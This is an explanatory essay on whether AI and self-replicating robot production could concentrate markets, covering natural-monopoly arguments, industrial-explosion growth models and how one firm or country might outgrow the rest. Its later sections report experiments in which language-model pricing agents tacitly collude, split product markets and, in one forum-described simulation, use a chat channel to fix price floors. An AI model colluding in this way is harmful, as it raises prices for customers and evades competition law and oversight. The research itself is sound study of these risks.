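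From 2010 to 2018, in industries where AI hiring grew one standard deviation faster, the top firm's share of sales rose by about 8 percentage points more and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration by about 30% more. From 2019 to 2025, the relationship between AI hiring and concentration almost disappeared, although AI hiring was growing faster than before. Markups continued to rise more in the industries that hired more AI staff, so competition had not obviously become tougher.

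Firooz and colleagues offer an explanation similar to the robot model. The most productive firms adopt AI first and gain sales, and smaller firms later adopt it and win back some of those sales. In their model, concentration peaks when about 15% of firms use AI. Since a Census Bureau survey put US adoption at about 18%, they expect further adoption to reduce concentration. The result also holds when firms can improve their AI with their own data, which might seem to favour the largest firms permanently.

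The 15% figure does not apply directly to factories because the Census survey counts businesses that use AI in any function, such as a furniture maker that drafts its advertisements with a chatbot. In the 2010–2015 study, only about 1% of French manufacturers had adopted robots. If automated production follows a similar curve, it could still be at the stage where concentration rises.

### Is AI a natural monopoly?

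A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more. If C is the cost of producing a given quantity, the condition for two firms that would split the output is

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI has features of a natural monopoly because training a model is expensive, answering one more question is cheap, and a popular model generates more data that can be used to improve it. Goldstein and Salib (2026) dispute each point in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, but they discuss only general-purpose AI models, so their answers may not all apply to factories.

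Goldstein and Salib argue that the effect of fixed costs depends on their size relative to the market. They estimate that a leading model costs very roughly $1 billion to train and $5 billion to run, and brings in more than $10 billion in revenue, which leaves room for more than one supplier. AI companies were still losing money overall, which Goldstein and Salib attribute mainly to spending on research and growth. They also give the example of a factory that could make every ping-pong ball the world wants. A second factory would be a waste, and its owner might never recover the cost. But if demand outgrows the first factory, a rival may be able to build the second more cheaply than the first firm could.

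This argument carries over fairly well to factories. A trained model can serve new customers as long as there are chips to run it, but a factory has a maximum output, and making more means buying more machines. For most products the world needs many plants, so the cost of building one is unlikely to keep all other producers out of the market.

Goldstein and Salib next argue that followers can catch up cheaply. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. By late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a better one for a little over $5 million. Critics point out that the $5 million figure leaves out the research that made the model possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI had research costs too, and that others can now use DeepSeek's methods. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. They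 argue that railways would hardly have been a natural monopoly if the cost of laying rail had fallen that fast.

Factories look more like the actual railways. Robot prices fell 40% over two decades, a rate that would halve them about every 27 years, roughly forty times slower than the estimate for AI training. This average price per robot ignores improvements in what robots can do, and prices could fall faster as robots begin to make robots. Still, a follower could copy a leader's software within months and then need years to build comparable plants.

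Goldstein and Salib say that AI companies now improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning, and that what users type matters much less. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems in virtual environments, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Of their arguments, this one carries over least well to physical production. They accept that data from users might matter again for physical work, such as when a model learns an electrician's job by watching real jobs on video. A simulated gripper can practise millions of times, but manufacturers may still have to find out on the factory floor how real parts differ from the simulation.

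They also point out that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have all had a claim to the best model in recent years, and that OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google although it had more money and computing power. This suggests that investors will sometimes back newcomers against a richer incumbent, which weakens the argument from cheap capital. Models also differ in ways that customers care about, so the market can support several. The same should be true of robots, since customers who weld car bodies and customers who pack vegetables will probably want different machines.

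No maker of industrial robots is close to a majority of its market either. But Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave out chips, cloud computing, lithography and the effects of owning several layers at once, and they agree that chips and cloud computing look more concentrated than AI models. An automated factory needs every layer, so even if they are right about models, a chipmaker or a firm that owns both the AI and the robots could still gain control of production.

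### Renting instead of owning

Small producers might avoid the fixed costs by renting robots. In the earlier example, automation had a fixed cost of $10 million a year. A rental company that developed one process and leased it to fifty firms, each making a million units, could spread that cost over 50 million units, or 20 cents each. Each small firm's cost per unit would be $16.20 plus the rental company's margin, and the total could be less than the $18 of the large firm that automated alone. Real savings would be smaller, because every site needs some engineering of its own.

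Renting robots would help small firms compete, but it might not spread control, because the rental company would still own the machines and could raise the rent or take them back. Fifty independent manufacturers could look like a competitive market even if one firm owned all their capacity.

Contract manufacturing, in which one firm designs a product and pays another to make it, has already had a similar effect in the chip industry, making design more competitive while production has stayed in very few hands. Companies such as Nvidia can design chips without owning a plant, which makes it far easier to enter the business, but many of them depend on TSMC to make their chips.

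Open models, which anyone can download and run, spread control more widely. According to Goldstein and Salib, companies including Meta, DeepSeek and Qwen release open models about as good as the best models from six months earlier. A manufacturer that runs such a model on its own computers doesn't have to send its data to the developer, and the developer cannot switch the model off. The manufacturer would still have to pay for the robots and the chips to run the model.

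## Could one producer outgrow all the others?

Factory robots have so far shifted sales towards large firms by a few percentage points over a decade or more. Self-replicating production could shift them much faster, because a producer whose factories build factories can use a lead in capacity to build a larger one. Most of the case for this comes from growth models, and their results depend heavily on how long the machines take to double and how quickly rivals can copy them.

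### Three stages

In a Forethought note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. A worker might wear a camera and microphone so that AI could watch the job and give advice in real time, while other AI systems planned the work of whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar guess that physical output could rise about tenfold. They multiply a twofold gain from bringing ordinary workers close to the level of the best, a threefold gain from running every firm as well as the top firms, and a twofold gain from office workers moving into manual jobs. The last gain looks too high for the world as a whole, where manual workers far outnumber office workers.

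This gain happens once, because people can only work so efficiently. In the second stage, robots and other machines replace human hands, and production becomes self-replicating. In the third, production shifts to atomic-scale machines, since small things, such as bacteria, can copy themselves faster than large ones.

One owner could most plausibly start to outgrow the others in the second stage. Before that, a producer has to hire people to grow, and its rivals can hire them too. Davidson and Hadshar also expect robots to lag well behind AI software. A developer that has trained a powerful model can run millions of copies at once, but building millions of humanoid robots will take years even after someone designs a perfect one.

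### How long would the first doubling take?

Davidson and Hadshar make two estimates, both for today's physical technology with cheap AI to run it. One divides the value of a sector's physical capital (its buildings, machines and other equipment) by the value the sector adds in a year. For US manufacturing in 2022 they give $5.4 billion of capital and $2.6 billion of value added. That must be a misprint for trillions, since ABB's robotics division alone has revenue of more than $2 billion. The slip doesn't affect the answer, which depends only on the ratio:

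5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

(Their summary table also has the formula upside down, which would give about half a year.)

This is how long the factories would take to produce their own worth if none of the new machines were used until the end. If each new machine were used immediately, the stock would grow at a continuous rate of 48% a year and double in about 1.4 years. Davidson and Hadshar leave out the wages that go into making capital goods, which are very roughly half the cost, because they expect the gain from running factories day and night to outweigh them. They also think AI control could speed up production by a factor of two to four, which would bring the estimate down to about a year or less.

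The other estimate asks how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot can work three times the hours, and Davidson and Hadshar assume that it also gets twice as much done per hour, so it produces $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, the payback time is

100,000 / 240,000 ≈ 0.42 years, or five months

Davidson and Hadshar consider this too short, because the $100,000 includes only a small share of the cost of a factory. If a factory normally pays for itself over ten years and the robots have to double in two, each robot must carry five times as much of that cost. Even if factory costs made up the whole $100,000, the robot would then cost $500,000 and produce $480,000 in the two years, so a two-year doubling looks roughly affordable. A much faster doubling doesn't look feasible, since factories take a year or two to build.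 But AI could shorten the doubling time by replacing engineers and managers, whose pay may be half the cost of a robot. Davidson and Hadshar again estimate about a year or less, though they trust this method less than the first.

The paper gives the first doubling time as "on the order of a year" in the main text but as a few years in the appendix. For comparison, the latest doubling of the world's robot stock took six years, and production of some popular goods, such as solar panels and electric cars, has doubled about every two years.

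Neither estimate properly accounts for the mines, power stations and steelworks that would have to grow along with the factories. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, includes them in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. In a simplified economy with one product, if a dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and energy and needs a dollar's worth of equipment that loses 5 cents of its value to wear each year, 45 cents is left to spend on new equipment. Capacity can then grow by 45% a year. Binder uses a method worked out by the mathematician John von Neumann to solve the same problem for 398 American industries together and find the mix that grows fastest.

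The table converts Binder's growth rates into doubling times. Each row adds an assumption to the rows above it.

| Assumption | Doubling time with today's working hours | Doubling time with plants staffed round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free and owners reinvest everything | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing cost what Binder expects | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
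| New buildings and equipment take time to come into use | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume about half of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

So three quite different methods give a doubling time of roughly one to three years. But they don't independently confirm each other, because all three assume that machines can already do every job in the chain.

### How fast can robots, mines and power scale?

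Binder's rates also apply to an economy that has already reorganised itself for growth. Machinery, now about 1% of American output, would have to reach about 17%. In a shorter account, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) expects the change to take several years. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the cognitive work people do.) Electricity would be one of the slower sectors because it is already large and needs a lot of capital. Binder expects it to double in about four years and again in another two.

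Minerals would probably not slow growth much. Binder expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines to need two or three times as much capital per tonne after several doublings of the economy, but mining is only about 1% of output. Oil is a tighter constraint, because building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the reserves. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels or nuclear plants lengthens the doubling time to about a year and a half, even with plants running round the clock. Binder's solar figure includes only four hours of battery storage. He agreed with a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* that this was not nearly enough for a reliable supply, so an economy that relied on solar power would grow more slowly than he calculated.

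Another reader thought that advanced chips might be the main bottleneck. Binder answered that chip production is a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that the economy could make up for slow chip plants by building more of them. He conceded that he hadn't investigated this in detail, and that his tables could hide the problem by grouping chipmaking with a larger industry. His reply also assumes that somebody can build more plants, which is hard while ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines they need.

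Denain and Rivière (2026) are more cautious in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for the research group Epoch AI. They start from existing factories and components and assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion. They estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They distrust that trend because it starts from almost nothing and reflects little productive use. Production of robot arms, a mature business, doubles about every eight years.

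The most immediate limit on humanoid production is the supply of precision reducers for the robots' joints. All the suitable reducers in the world would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think suppliers could expand considerably, since reducers are much easier to make than chips. New factories take at best six to nine months to build in China, and two years or more in most Western countries.

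Denain and Rivière then suppose that, at the end of 2027, robots suddenly become useful enough for demand to be nearly unlimited. They consider a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would need things to go unusually well. If each robot did the work of six people, as Davidson and Hadshar assume, a year's output of 10 million would replace 60 million workers, in a world where billions do physical work. But Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that help build robots, which they expect to speed up production after the first few waves. Their figures are therefore a better guide to the years before an industrial explosion than to the explosion itself.

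Many economists would reject the premise, and most do not expect AI to speed up growth very much. Binder argues that their forecasts implicitly assume full automation will not happen. He accepts that this assumption may be correct, so his result is conditional on full automation. A reader who reposted an interview with him, Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

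### When growth changes shares

Fast growth alone does not change who is ahead. Suppose two producers have capacities of 60 and 40 and both double every year. After three years they have 480 and 320, and the leader still has 60% of the total.

A head start changes producers' shares of output even if they all later grow at the same rate. Binder points out that if output doubles every year, a producer that starts two years early has four times the output of an otherwise equal rival, or 80% of their combined output. With four such rivals, it would have only half of the total.

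One producer could also outgrow the others by saving more. If machines could grow at 80% a year with everything reinvested, an owner that reinvested all its output would grow at that rate, and one that reinvested half would grow at 40%. If they started equal, the first owner would have about 69% of their combined capacity after two years and 88% after five. It could do this without better technology or a larger initial size, but only if it could go for years without paying out much to its shareholders or citizens.

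Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by Davidson, is about a third possibility, in which growth itself accelerates. He wants to know whether a country could get what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else, without attacking anybody. His model has each economy growing at a rate proportional to its own size. If Y is output and k is a constant, then dY/dt = kY², and the solution is

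Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

If two producers start at 60 and 40, the leader reaches 60 / (1 − 0.9) = 600 when 60kt = 0.9. At that time 40kt = 0.6, so the follower has reached 40 / (1 − 0.6) = 100. The leader's share has risen from 60% to 86%, although both producers grow according to the same equation.

The follower is on the same growth path as the leader but some years behind, and the same delay means a larger proportional gap in output as growth speeds up. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss why having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year technological lead. Economies have doubled about every 30 years, so a country twice as large as another on the same path is roughly 30 years ahead. If output later doubled every three years and the follower stayed 30 years behind, the leader would be ten doublings ahead,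 with about a thousand times the follower's output.

Growth would accelerate if machines got cheaper as producers made more of them, an effect called the learning curve. Davidson and Hadshar have no reliable data on robots, so they guess from studies of other industries that the growth rate would double after the stock of robots had doubled between one and five times. Their figure for the economy as a whole is three. Davidson's equation uses the fastest end of that range, with the growth rate doubling each time output doubles. The table compares it with a slower version in which the growth rate doubles once for every three doublings of output.

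| Leader's capacity | Follower's capacity, Davidson's equation | Leader's share | Follower's capacity, slower version | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 60% | 40 | 60% |
| 120 | 60 | 67% | 73 | 62% |
| 600 | 100 | 86% | 266 | 69% |
| 6,000 | 118 | 98% | 1,284 | 82% |

In the slower version the leader's share still rises, but the leader must grow a hundredfold to gain a share that it would have after less than tenfold growth under Davidson's equation. Neither version can hold indefinitely. Davidson's equation gives the leader infinite output when 60kt reaches 1, which is impossible. Davidson and Hadshar suggest, by analogy with fruit flies and rats, that machines might eventually double in days or weeks, and in the end energy and space would run short.

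### Rivals that trade

In the model, each producer is self-contained, but real producers trade. Suppose three have capacities of 40, 30 and 30. Without trade, the largest outgrows each of the others. If the two smaller ones trade so freely that they grow as a single economy of 60, they outgrow the largest. By the time their combined capacity reaches 600, the former leader has 100, or 14% of the total.

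A producer can therefore be sure of outgrowing a united opposition only if it starts with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter of world GDP, but Davidson thinks it could pass one half if it led in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold around the industrial revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would rise from 25% to about 73% (200/275). Britain is a weak precedent, because it started from about 1% and its rise took some four centuries. A bloc is a more realistic candidate, since the United States and its allies together already have more than half.

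If a bloc outgrew everyone else, its members would have reason to worry that some of them could be left behind next. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them combine and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, that AI might help members make binding promises, and that a single country has a government to stop parts of it from breaking away. An alliance of rival firms would have less to hold it together, unless the firms merged.

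No country makes everything it needs. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. If the leader had more than half of world output before the break, it would still have more than half afterwards and would keep outgrowing the rest. Regaining the lost output takes about 1.6 doublings, which is a month and a half if output doubles every month and over a year and a half if it doubles yearly. The delay is therefore short only when growth is very fast. A gradual separation would reduce output less, and Davidson finds it especially plausible.

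A firm depends much more on outsiders. Even a company with the best AI and robots would still need inputs that other companies control. A supplier with a monopoly could demand a large share of the gains, or wait a few months for a second customer. The leader could buy some suppliers and try to replace others, but replacing them takes time, and its lead may not last that long.

### Copying the leader

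The objection Davidson takes most seriously is technological diffusion. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades partly because they could adopt technology that already existed. A rival can also train its AI model on the answers of another company's model, and anyone who gets hold of a robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

In the model, partial copying slows the drift to concentration but does not stop it. Suppose each producer's growth rate depends on its own output plus half of its rival's, and the two again start at 60 and 40. The leader then has 69% of combined output when its own output reaches 600, compared with 86% without copying, and 81% when it reaches 6,000, compared with 98%. If each producer's growth rate depended on all of its rival's output as well as its own, the shares would stay at 60% and 40%.

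Davidson thinks a leading country could stop most of the copying only with a large, coordinated effort, because its own companies would want to sell abroad. He gives the example of American AI that tells German workers how to build robots in German factories. Both sides would gain, and the new factories would be in Germany. Since most of the world's workers and existing plants are outside the United States, he expects most manufacturing to happen elsewhere even if America is far ahead in AI. It is less clear who would own those factories. American companies might buy them, or keep most of the profit by charging heavily for the AI.

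Sceptics reply that leaks would shrink as AI took over research. Today thousands of engineers know how a product works, and some of them change jobs or sell secrets. If AI did the work inside one company's data centre, few people would have anything to leak. The leader's AI might also help it keep out hackers. This is plausible for design files and production methods, but such secrecy would do much less to protect products that the leader sells.

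Copying also has to keep pace with the leader. Suppose a rival needs a year to take apart a new machine, understand it and start making its own. In that year, the leader's capacity would double once if it doubles yearly, but grow 4,096-fold if it doubles monthly, in which case the copy would probably be obsolete. Followers with good AI could copy much faster, though, and they would start with a working example. So copying would do a lot to limit the leader's advantage if rivals have comparable AI, but little if the leader can keep them months behind while its factories double every few weeks. The evidence from AI models favours the followers so far, since open models have stayed close behind the best ones, and yearly doubling would give them plenty of time.

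Even a very large lead might be temporary, because the leader's growth would slow once it reached the limits of technology, and followers could then catch up. Davidson responds that the leader might claim unowned resources before others do, above all in space, because only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A producer with 90% of output that took 90% of those resources could keep its share permanently. This is the most speculative step in the argument.

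### One company against the world

Davidson calls it unlikely but "surprisingly plausible" that a single company could outgrow all the others. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might gain one by automating its own research before anyone else, improving its models quickly and then buying up most of the world's AI chips. It would also have to hold off regulators and rivals for months or years. No AI developer has kept the lead for that long in recent years.

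The company would then need more physical capital than everyone else combined. The world has about $400 trillion of it, and nobody could buy that much. Davidson generously supposes that the company gets $1 trillion of capital that can copy itself. The number of doublings it needs to match the rest is

log₂(400 / 1) ≈ 8.6

Nine doublings would bring it to $512 trillion. The time this takes depends far more on the doubling time than on the initial sum.

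| Initial capital | Doublings to reach $400 trillion | Time at monthly doubling | Time at quarterly doubling | Time at yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 12.0 | 12 months | 3.0 years | 12.0 years |
| $1 trillion | 8.6 | 8.6 months | 2.2 years | 8.6 years |
| $10 trillion | 5.3 | 5.3 months | 1.3 years | 5.3 years |

If the company started with $1 trillion and doubled its stock every month, it could pass the rest of the world in about nine months. If the stock doubled yearly, as Davidson and Hadshar estimate, this would take almost nine years, and rivals would very probably develop comparable AI and start building their own factories in that time. Accelerating growth would shorten this. If the growth rate doubled smoothly with every three doublings of the stock, a company that started with a one-year doubling time would need about 3.7 years. To finish in nine months,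 it would have to start with a doubling time of about 2.4 months, which is still far faster than any estimate for today's technology.

Davidson originally thought monthly doubling was unlikely soon after AGI arrived. He later added a correction saying that he had considered the wrong moment. AI that could do its developers' jobs might improve its own software very rapidly for a while, and the company would run its factories with the resulting AI. Better AI might find much faster ways to build, so he now thinks it more plausible that a company's capital could double quickly enough. He has not changed his overall verdict of plausible but unlikely. His argument now depends more on what very advanced AI could invent, which nobody can measure yet.

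A company has one advantage over a country, which is that its managers can refuse sales that would help rivals catch up, whereas a government has to restrain many competing firms. Davidson therefore expects diffusion to be less of a problem for a company. But refusing sales gives up revenue, and the company needs money for its first trillion dollars of capital.

Governments are also more likely to stop a company than to stop one another. Davidson expects the company's own government to have very strong national security reasons to intervene, because industrial capacity on that scale could also produce weapons. The company could respond by lobbying, fighting in court and making officials dependent on its services. China's ban on SoftBank's purchase of ABB's robotics division shows that governments already block much smaller expansions when they see a threat.

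Binder doubts that regulation could prevent an industrial explosion everywhere, because any country that allowed one would soon be much richer than those that did not. This argument is about growth in general and gives little reason to think that a particular company could escape government control. If a firm moved to a permissive country, its factories would still be on land controlled by a government that could tax or seize them.

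## Do rival producers restrain one another through the market?

Competitors, as well as governments, can restrain a large producer. If a company charges $20,000 for a robot that costs $10,000 to make, a rival with similar costs can offer one for $18,000 and take its customers, or an outsider can build a factory and enter the market. Both responses take time, and the producer can overcharge in the meantime. The rival needs spare capacity, customers may have to rewrite their software for a different machine, and the outsider has to build its factory first.

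Suppliers and large customers can restrain producers too. In *American Capitalism* (1952), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith called this countervailing power. A carmaker that wants 10,000 robots can bargain for a discount, and one that owns a robot maker, as Hyundai does, can threaten to supply itself. But a carmaker that gets cheap robots doesn't have to lower the price of its cars, and a workshop that buys three robots has little bargaining power. Galbraith also counted trade unions as a countervailing power, and they would lose most of their power in factories that need no workers.

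### How much do extra rivals lower prices?

The usual starting point is a model by the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, who published it in 1838. Each firm decides how much to make, taking its rivals' output as given, and the price settles where buyers will take the total. A firm that makes one more robot lowers the price of every robot sold. If it has 20% of the market, it bears only a fifth of that loss and its rivals bear the rest, so it produces more than a monopolist would. In equilibrium each firm's markup is

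(P − cᵢ) / P = sᵢ / ε

where P is the price, cᵢ is what it costs firm i to make one more unit, sᵢ is its market share and ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises 1%. Weighting each firm's markup by its market share and adding them up gives

average markup = (s₁² + … + s_N²) / ε = HHI / ε

Suppose the elasticity is 2 and a robot costs $10,000 to make.

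| Equal firms | HHI | Markup as a share of price | Price of the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 50% | $20,000 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 25% | $13,333 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 10% | $11,111 |

Adding a second firm lowers the price by almost $6,700, and adding the next three lowers it by about $2,200 more in total. The humanoid market had an HHI of about 0.20 in the third quarter of 2026, so on these assumptions its average markup would be about 10%. But nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for humanoids, and many makers may be selling at a loss to win customers.

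Price competition can be fiercer than in Cournot's model. If two firms sell identical products and each could supply the whole market, each gains by undercutting the other until the price reaches cost. Cournot's model fits factories better because a firm has to build capacity before it can sell, so no rival can quickly take over the whole market. Self-replicating production would make capacity easier to add, which should bring prices closer to cost if the firms keep competing.

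### When can rivals keep prices high together?

Rivals may do better by cooperating against their customers. Suppose N identical firms all charge the monopoly price and share the monopoly profit π equally, so that each earns π/N per period. A firm that undercuts the others slightly takes the whole market and earns π for one period. The others then cut their prices to cost, and nobody earns anything afterwards. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of a dollar that arrives next period. Cooperating pays if

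(π/N) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = π / (N(1 − δ)) ≥ π

which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/N

Two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to sustain collusion, and five need at least 0.8. Collusion is harder to sustain with more firms because each has a smaller share of the profit to lose and more of the market to gain by undercutting the others.

A "period" here is the time rivals take to notice a price cut and respond, and software shortens it. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion between AI-run firms, describes how automated repricing speeds up competition until monitoring and retaliation reinforce each other at machine speed. The next table shows how a shorter period changes the condition if money earns 10% a year.

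| Time rivals take to respond | Discount factor | Most firms that could sustain the monopoly price |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.75 | 4 |
| 1 year | 0.91 | 11 |
| 1 month | 0.992 | 126 |
| 1 day | 0.9997 | about 3,800 |

The condition shows only that a high price could last once firms had settled on it, and nobody expects 3,800 firms to collude. Competing in every period is also stable, however patient the firms are. So when responses are fast, the main obstacle to collusion is choosing a common price without discussing it. American courts usually treat an agreement to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal in itself, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). Tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without an agreement, is much harder to prosecute.

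Robot makers may find it harder to collude than petrol stations, which post their prices publicly. Manufacturers often negotiate big orders in private, and a secret discount could go unnoticed for a year. Technological change also weakens the threat of a price war. If rivals take a year to respond, and there is a 20% chance each year that a new technology makes the market worthless, a one-year discount factor of 0.91 falls to 0.91 × 0.8 = 0.73. That is high enough to sustain collusion among three firms but not among five. A producer that expects to outgrow its rivals has less reason to fear their retaliation. Steady growth in the whole market makes collusion easier to sustain, because future profits are larger than today's.

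### Can pricing software learn to collude?

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a form of trial and error. Each kept a table of the estimated long-run profit from each of 15 prices, given only the previous period's prices, and updated one entry after every move. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had designed them to cooperate.

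Calvano and colleagues scored the pricing programs' profits on a scale from 0% (competitive) to 100% (monopoly). Pairs of programs scored between 70% and 90%, depending on how they learned. In a representative setting, two firms reached 85%, three reached 64% and four reached 56%. When the experimenters forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. With a discount factor of 0.35, too low for the threat of punishment to deter price cuts, the score fell to 16%. This is good evidence that punishment, rather than a failure to learn to compete, kept prices high.

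The programs learned slowly, taking an average of 850,000 periods to settle in one typical setting, which is about eight years if prices change every five minutes. A firm could train its program in advance, but that might not help much. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the score fell from 85% to about 20% before it recovered.

Language models don't need this long period of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 to maximise long-run profit while setting prices for rival firms over 300 periods. Prices rose well above the competitive level. The firms earned close to monopoly profits when the instructions repeated the importance of profit. When the instructions instead added that a lower price usually sells more, prices were lower but still above the competitive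 level. The researchers also returned to an earlier point in some runs and added a sentence about avoiding price wars to a model's notes. The model's next price rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup, so avoiding price wars probably explains part of the high prices, though perhaps not a large part. A later version of the paper reports similar results with the much newer GPT-5.2.

Collusion is easiest among identical agents. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the agents, most of which ran on the open model DeepSeek-R1. "Patient" agents were told to care about future profit, and short-sighted ones were not.

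| Firms in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| 2 patient agents | 22% |
| 3 patient agents | 36% |
| 4 patient agents | 11% |
| 5 patient agents | 3% |
| 1 patient and 1 short-sighted agent | 10% |
| 2 agents, one with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| 1 language model and 1 Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| 1 larger and 1 smaller language model | 21% |

Differences in patience, information or type of algorithm weakened collusion, but differences in model size did not, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Five firms were enough to bring prices close to the competitive level, although prices were further above it with three firms than with two.

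A more recent experiment, Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), gives less reason to rely on variety among models. It ran four-firm markets with the cheapest models from four providers. Four copies of Claude captured 79% of the possible gain from collusion, four of Gemini 72% and four of DeepSeek 24%. Four copies of GPT captured none, but only because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. Two Geminis and two Claudes together captured 92%. When each firm used a different model, the average fell to 2%, though 3 of the 20 runs ended near the monopoly outcome. Across all the mixed markets, collusion was not significantly lower than in the uniform ones, and the fall in the four-model market lost statistical significance after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons.

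Firms that bought the same model might still use it differently. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied firms selling identical products, where competition should drive prices down to cost. Language models kept prices high when they saw the full history, including their rivals' prices, and set a new price every period. They moved towards competitive prices when they worked from summaries and updated only every 25 or 50 periods. Most of the study's conventional learning programs also reached competitive prices. The seven in the main comparison did not include Q-learning, so this result doesn't directly contradict Calvano and colleagues.

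In manufacturing, the choice of product can matter as much as the price. Lee describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024) in which two firms run by language models decided how much to make of two products. Each firm withdrew from the product its rival could make more cheaply, turning two competitive markets into two monopolies. Two carmakers' AI planners could plausibly divide vans and trucks the same way without exchanging messages. Models that can send messages may coordinate more directly. In a simulated auction described in a forum post, *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to set price floors, although they had been told only to seek profit.

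There is much less field evidence. According to Lee's summary, Assad and colleagues (2024) found that the profit margins of German petrol stations rose when both stations in a local two-station market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This fits the experimental results, but petrol is a standard product with a public price, and no comparable study covers robots or robot-made goods.

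Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, expect AI shoppers to compare offers more easily than people can, which could also help buyers by making producers compete harder. But they point out that AI agents might be able to read each other's source code. A firm's agent could then be written to cooperate only if its rivals' code commits them to cooperate too. Such firms could sustain a high price even if they met only once, so the condition on the discount factor would no longer matter.

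### Do shared investors weaken competition?

Under common ownership, the same investors hold large stakes in several competing firms. An investor who owns 5% of each of five robot makers gains nothing when one takes a customer from another by cutting its price. If managers act on that interest, they will count some of their rivals' profit as their own. Let λ be the weight they put on a dollar of a rival's profit. Cournot's formula becomes

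average markup = (HHI + λ(1 − HHI)) / ε

With five equal firms, an elasticity of 2 and λ = 0.25, the markup is (0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8) / 2 = 20%, twice what it would be if the firms had separate owners. At λ = 1 the five firms behave like a monopoly.

Economists disagree about whether managers behave this way. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu (2018) estimated that common ownership raised US airline ticket prices by 3% to 7%. Other economists re-examined the data and attributed the link to market shares rather than shareholder overlap. Sceptics also question how a diversified fund would communicate its wishes to the people who set the price of a particular flight. In the theoretical model of *Characteristics Design* (2026), common ownership has a limited effect because each firm keeps some market power with or without it.

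The case that shared ownership reduces competition seems stronger when one investor holds a few large stakes and sits on boards than when an index fund holds small stakes in many firms. SoftBank, which has stakes in several robotics companies, is closer to the first kind. But holding stakes in both a robot maker and a firm that writes robot software may encourage the two to cooperate without reducing competition between robot makers.

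### What if every producer depends on one AI supplier?

Competition among manufacturers does little for customers if all of them have to buy AI from a single company. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model a country that imports its AI. Many firms sell slightly different products, and newcomers can enter freely. The AI supplier can charge each firm a fixed access fee and a usage fee for each unit it makes. It can raise these fees until a firm would do just as well with its old production method. The highest usage fee that firms will accept is

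m × (F / (F + φ))^(1/(σ − 1)) − w

where m is the unit cost of the old method, w is the cost of the labour that each unit still needs with AI, F is the firm's other fixed cost, φ is the access fee and σ measures how readily customers switch between products.

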